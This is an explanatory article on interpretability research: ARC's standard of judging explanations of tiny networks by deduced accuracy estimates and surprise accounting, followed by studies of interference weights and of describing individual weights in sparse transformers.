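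To judge a deduced estimate, ARC compares it with sampling at the same computing cost. If a model's true accuracy is $a$, the expected squared error from $n$ random runs is

$$\frac{a(1-a)}{n}$$

ARC conjectures that some deductive method can always do at least this well, given suitable advice about the network's structure. It calls this the matching sampling principle. The advice could simply include the accuracy, so ARC's version of the principle requires good estimates across many related questions. For AlgZoo, the researchers suggest adding random noise to a model's weights and averaging the squared error over many noisy copies. A method that always gave an estimate of 95% might be very accurate for one model but would be wrong for copies with different accuracies.

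### A network with ten parameters

The smallest network that ARC explains in detail finds the position of the second-largest of two numbers, which is the position of the smaller one. It isn't a transformer. It is a recurrent network that reads $x_0$ and then $x_1$, updating two neurons each time:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}x_0), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{rec}}h_1 + W_{\text{in}}x_1), \qquad \text{logits} = W_{\text{out}}h_2$$

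The three matrices have 2, 4 and 4 entries. The inputs are real numbers, so we can't list them all, but we can list the regions of inputs where the same neurons are active. Within each region, the logits follow a single linear formula.

Rescaling the neurons makes $W_{\text{in}}$ equal to $(1, -1)$ without changing the outputs. We can then write

$$W_{\text{rec}} = \begin{pmatrix}-p & q\\ r & -s\end{pmatrix}$$

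In the trained network, all four letters stand for positive numbers, with $p$ and $s$ at most 1 and $q$ and $r$ at least 1. The first neuron favours position 0 and the second favours position 1. Let $A$ and $B$ be the strengths of these two effects, and let $\Delta$ be the logit for position 1 minus the logit for position 0. The answer is right if $\Delta$ is positive when $x_0$ is larger and negative when $x_1$ is larger. When $x_0$ is positive, there are three regions:

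| Region | Active neurons | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 < px_0$ | second | $B(rx_0 - x_1)$, always positive |
| $px_0 < x_1 < rx_0$ | both | $(Ap + Br)x_0 - (A + B)x_1$ |
| $x_1 > rx_0$ | first | $-A(x_1 - px_0)$, always negative |

Because $p$ is at most 1 and $r$ is at least 1, $x_0$ is larger throughout the first region and $x_1$ is larger throughout the last, so the network is always correct in both. Mistakes can occur only in the middle region, which contains the line where the two numbers are equal. The network is exactly correct in that region only if the coefficients $Ap + Br$ and $A + B$ match. A negative $x_0$ gives three more regions with the same pattern, and the network is exactly correct in the middle one only if $Aq + Bs$ matches $A + B$.

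In the trained network, both pairs of coefficients match to about one part in 2,048. The line where the network changes its answer is therefore tilted from the correct line by about 1/4,096 of a radian in each of the two middle regions. ARC tests the network on numbers from a standard normal distribution, which spreads pairs evenly in all directions around zero. The error rate is therefore the sum of the two tilts divided by a full turn, or $1/(2\pi \times 2{,}048)$, which is about 1 in 13,000 and very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate with similar precision by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs, while the deduction takes a handful of operations.

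The working also shows that setting $p$, $q$, $r$ and $s$ all to 1 removes the errors. The neurons then become $\max(0, x_1 - x_0)$ and $\max(0, x_0 - x_1)$. ARC's hand-built version uses these values and is always right. Its final neurons do the same job as those of the comparing network in the two-token example.

### Counting bits of surprise

A deduced estimate can be accurate because the researcher checked a huge number of cases one by one. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) offers a second measure that penalizes those checks. It adds the surprise in the explanation itself (how many times something in it happened to work out) to the surprise that remains in the model's behaviour once we have the explanation. Both are measured in bits. A fact with a probability of one half adds one bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 2,048 adds 11.

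The example is a logic circuit with eight true-or-false inputs that outputs "true" for all 256 combinations. A final OR gate joins its top and bottom halves.

| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits still unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which is true three-quarters of the time | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
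| Each AND in one half also matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation shows that the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half, so one of them must be true. By itself, the third explanation barely improves on the second, but the fourth depends on it.

ARC applies the same accounting to the ten-parameter network. Checking the signs of all ten parameters takes 10 bits, and checking whether each recurrent weight is above or below 1 takes 4. Comparing the coefficients in the four outer regions takes another 4. The two near-matches in the middle regions take 11 bits each. The total is about 40 bits, and almost nothing about the accuracy remains unexplained.

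The third item may be unnecessary. In the formulas above, the ratio of the coefficients in each outer region is $p$, $q$, $r$ or $s$, and the second item already includes comparing these with 1. Leaving out the third item would reduce the total to about 36. The difference is small, but it shows that the total depends partly on how the researcher divides up the checks.

ARC considers a model fully understood when the total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting it. Nobody can measure that number directly for most trained networks, but it can't exceed the number of bits in the weights. ARC says only that 40 bits is plausible for the ten-parameter network, because training probably had to bring the coefficients in the middle regions close together.

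### Why running every input may not be enough

Running every input satisfies the first half of ARC's standard. It gives the exact accuracy and makes no assumptions about untested inputs. The difficulty is the number of separate results it leaves unexplained. If each right answer would otherwise be a lucky guess, the cost is the number of inputs multiplied by the bits needed to pick one answer. These rough totals treat every answer as right and store each weight in 32 bits:

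| Model | Cost of checking every input | Bits in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing network (not a transformer) | 4 | 192 |
| Addition modulo 113 | about 87,000 | about 7.3 million |
| Largest of four | about 101 million | about 266,000 |

For the max-of-four model, the full list of results takes nearly 400 times as many bits as the weights. The weights produce all those right answers, so the list can't be a full explanation. The modular addition model's list takes no more bits than its weights, but the weights set only an upper limit on the length of a full explanation. A few waves account for most of that model's behaviour, so a shorter explanation may exist.

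At the other extreme, the comparing network's four results take just 4 bits, so even checking the signs of its six weights would take more. ARC accepts that a lookup table is a good enough explanation when no other explanation takes fewer bits in total. But the table doesn't show whether a network compares its inputs or counts them. Surprise accounting measures how well we can explain a chosen fact, here the accuracy, and two different mechanisms can have the same accuracy.

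### Features without an estimate

ARC's next network has 32 parameters and finds the second-largest of three numbers. Even for a network this small, an explanation that listed every region would be too long, so the researchers used approximate symmetries in the weights to cover several regions at once. They produced two estimates that used different amounts of compute, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. They think they more or less fully understand this network, but they are less sure than they were about the smaller one.

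The third network has 16 neurons and 432 parameters, takes ten numbers as input, and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers looked for neurons with recognisable roles, and found four whose roles can be read almost directly from the weights. The table shows the values these four neurons would have if the input began 3, 1, 5, 2 and the weights were exactly the whole numbers they resemble.

| Number just read | Neuron 2: largest before this number | Neuron 4: increase in the largest | Neuron 7: shortfall from the largest | Neuron 6: the same, ignoring the previous number |
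|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

In the last row, neuron 7 contains 5 − 2 = 3. Neuron 6 ignores the 5, so it contains 3 − 2 = 1. Because they differ, the ignored number must be the largest, and adding 2 to neuron 6 gives the second-largest, 3. Another neuron works like neuron 6 but ignores the number two places back.

ARC extended this idea to a hand-built network that leaves out each of the ten numbers in turn. This network is right 99% of the time, but it needs 22 neurons, so it can't explain the 16-neuron trained network neuron by neuron. Most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have dense connections that the researchers couldn't match to anything in the hand-built one. They also haven't worked out how the small departures from whole-number weights affect the answers. They describe the explanation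 as incomplete because it doesn't yield an adequate estimate of the accuracy.

The target is hard to meet even though the network is small. With 10,000 random runs, sampling typically gets within about 0.2 percentage points of the true accuracy. That takes about 29 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in less than a second. ARC has posed matching this performance as an open challenge, and would regard success on most of the larger AlgZoo models as a major breakthrough.

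Readers of the release have since made progress on the 432-parameter network. One found a formula, based on the two largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest appeared, that explains 99.2% of the variance in the inputs to four neurons. The formula doesn't cover ten other neurons or explain how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

Another reader, Keane, sorted the neurons into groups that compare numbers, groups that keep time and groups that connect the two. Setting all but the two largest inputs to zero raised the accuracy to 100%, so the mistakes depend on the other eight numbers. Keane also found that the set of active neurons is fairly predictable after a large input, so several steps can be combined into one linear calculation. Neither reader's posted summary includes an estimate of the network's accuracy.

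AlgZoo also contains transformers, but the three networks ARC explains in the release are all recurrent. The best evidence that this standard can work for a transformer comes from ARC's earlier draft on a max-of-four model. According to ARC, the draft's argument roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of assuming the worst case, and its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds are.

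### Whether the standard is too strict

ARC suggests that researchers have put too little work into fully understanding small models partly because they are unsure what "explanation" and "full understanding" mean. Its standard defines both terms, which also makes gaps in an interpretation easier to see. For example, the interpretation of the max-of-four models attributes many of their errors to close contests. By ARC's standard, it is unfinished until someone can calculate from the tables how many close contests the model should get wrong.

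Deduced estimates could also reveal failures too rare for sampling to find. In an example from ARC, a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about $10^{18}$ runs to measure the disaster's probability. Someone who knew the conditions were independent could measure each one separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results. When we can run every input, we find the rare failures anyway, so the estimate is mainly useful for testing the reading of the model.

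However, there are good reasons not to treat the standard as a pass mark. Sampling is very hard to beat at estimating average accuracy, and a reading may correctly predict the effects of many interventions before it can match sampling on that one number. ARC's aim also differs from that of most people who read small transformers. It expects some explanations to be as large as the network, and possibly just as hard for a person to follow, so an algorithm might pass the test without helping anyone understand the model. ARC says that "interpretability" may not be the right word for its approach.

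Most progress so far has been on untrained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) describes a method that beats sampling on wide feed-forward networks with random weights, without running them. ARC has since launched a public contest to improve on it. For trained networks, a method must also use the structure that training has added to improve its estimate. An ARC researcher wrote in 2026 that the group didn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

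### Weights with no useful role

Some of what an interpretation leaves unexplained may serve no purpose. Suppose a model has to copy three tokens but can use only two numbers to represent each one. The most even arrangement places the three vectors 120° apart, so each token has a score of 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the others. The −0.5s arise because three vectors can't all be at right angles in two dimensions, and they carry no information about the task.

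Turner, Wu and Batson of Anthropic studied such side effects in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026). Their one-layer transformer has 2.9 million parameters, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and residual vectors of 256 numbers. They multiplied out its weights into tables much like the QK table, the OV table and the direct path. To include the feed-forward layer, they trained a second network to imitate it using 4,096 components, called features, which are usually easier to interpret than neurons. The tables have about 331 million entries. The model has far too many possible inputs to run them all, so they measured each entry's effects on samples of text.

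They used two measures. An entry's effectiveness is roughly how much it changes the model's predictions. For an entry of size $w$ that acts directly on one logit, it is

$$\tfrac12\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[s^2\,p(1-p)\right]$$

where $s$ is the strength of the entry's source, such as 1 when a token is present and 0 when it isn't, and $p$ is the probability the model gives to the affected token. An entry of size 2 whose source is always present scores 0.5 if $p$ is one half, but only 0.0002 if $p$ is 1 in 10,000. The second measure, helpfulness, is how much the average loss rises when the entry is removed. An interference weight is an entry that has no real effect or makes predictions worse.

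In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". The largest entry for "IN" in the direct path favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This entry is harmful whenever it has any effect, but other parts of the model usually outweigh it. It is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective entries for "IN". Sorting the entries by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, both of which are sensible continuations.

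Large entries can also mislead when their effects cancel out. One feature responds to line breaks in computer code, yet its largest positive entries come from positions in the text. Positions also affect the feature through attention, and the two contributions add up to nearly a constant. The entries that matter most include negative ones that stop the feature from responding to other kinds of blank space. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, however, the largest entries were also among the most helpful.

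Turner and colleagues hoped that removing interference would leave a model sparse enough to read. Removing the least effective 70% of entries raised the loss by only 0.01, compared with a total loss of 3.38. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But the remaining 15% amounts to about 50 million entries, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. In a random sample, almost half of all entries were helpful on average, though many only slightly. Keeping 90% of the total benefit in that sample would take 2.4% of its entries, and the same share of all entries would be about eight million.

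The researchers think better features would shorten the list more than a better ranking of its entries would. In a max-of-four model, the tokens are already the natural units and the tables have only 12,800 entries, so one could calculate both measures exactly by averaging over every input. That would show which irregularities in the tables affect the answers and which we can safely ignore when interpreting the model.

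### Describing one weight at a time

Another approach is to train models in which most weights are zero, then check how many of the remaining weights have a clear role. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested this on two sparse transformers, with about 98% and 99% of their weights set to zero, and two dense ones. For each non-zero weight they sampled, they gave a language model the passages where removing the weight most changed the transformer's predictions. The language model then wrote up to 100 short Python functions meant to identify such places.

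To test a function, the researchers removed the weight everywhere except in the places the function selected. Keeping the weight in those places should restore at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else should recover no more than 25%. The function also has to select no more than half of the text, since one that selected everything would restore all the performance without explaining anything. For one weight in a model of computer code, a function that selects the words "import" and "from" passed almost perfectly.

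| Model | Weights that passed on one new text sample | Weights that passed reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives the share for sparse models as 12 to 31%, which matches neither column. About 10 to 15% is the safer figure for descriptions that hold up reliably. Either way, the sparse models do much better than the dense ones, and the gap is wider under the stricter test. Weights with larger effects were also more likely to pass, and about a quarter of those in the sparse models did.

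These percentages don't measure how much of the model the researchers understand. A description specifies when a weight matters but not what it does there, and the method doesn't combine the descriptions into an account of the whole model's accuracy. The descriptions can still reveal detail that a label for a whole neuron hides. For example, the descriptions of one neuron's nine input weights in the code model separate numbers with one, two and three digits, although the neuron as a whole seems simply to detect numbers.

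A weight without a description may still be meaningful. The pass rate varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the functions. The tokens available to the functions can also matter. For example, one weight helps stop the code model from closing a quotation too early. When the functions could use only the current token, the best one scored −0.98, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. When they could also use the previous eight tokens, the best score rose to 0.83, and the weight passed.
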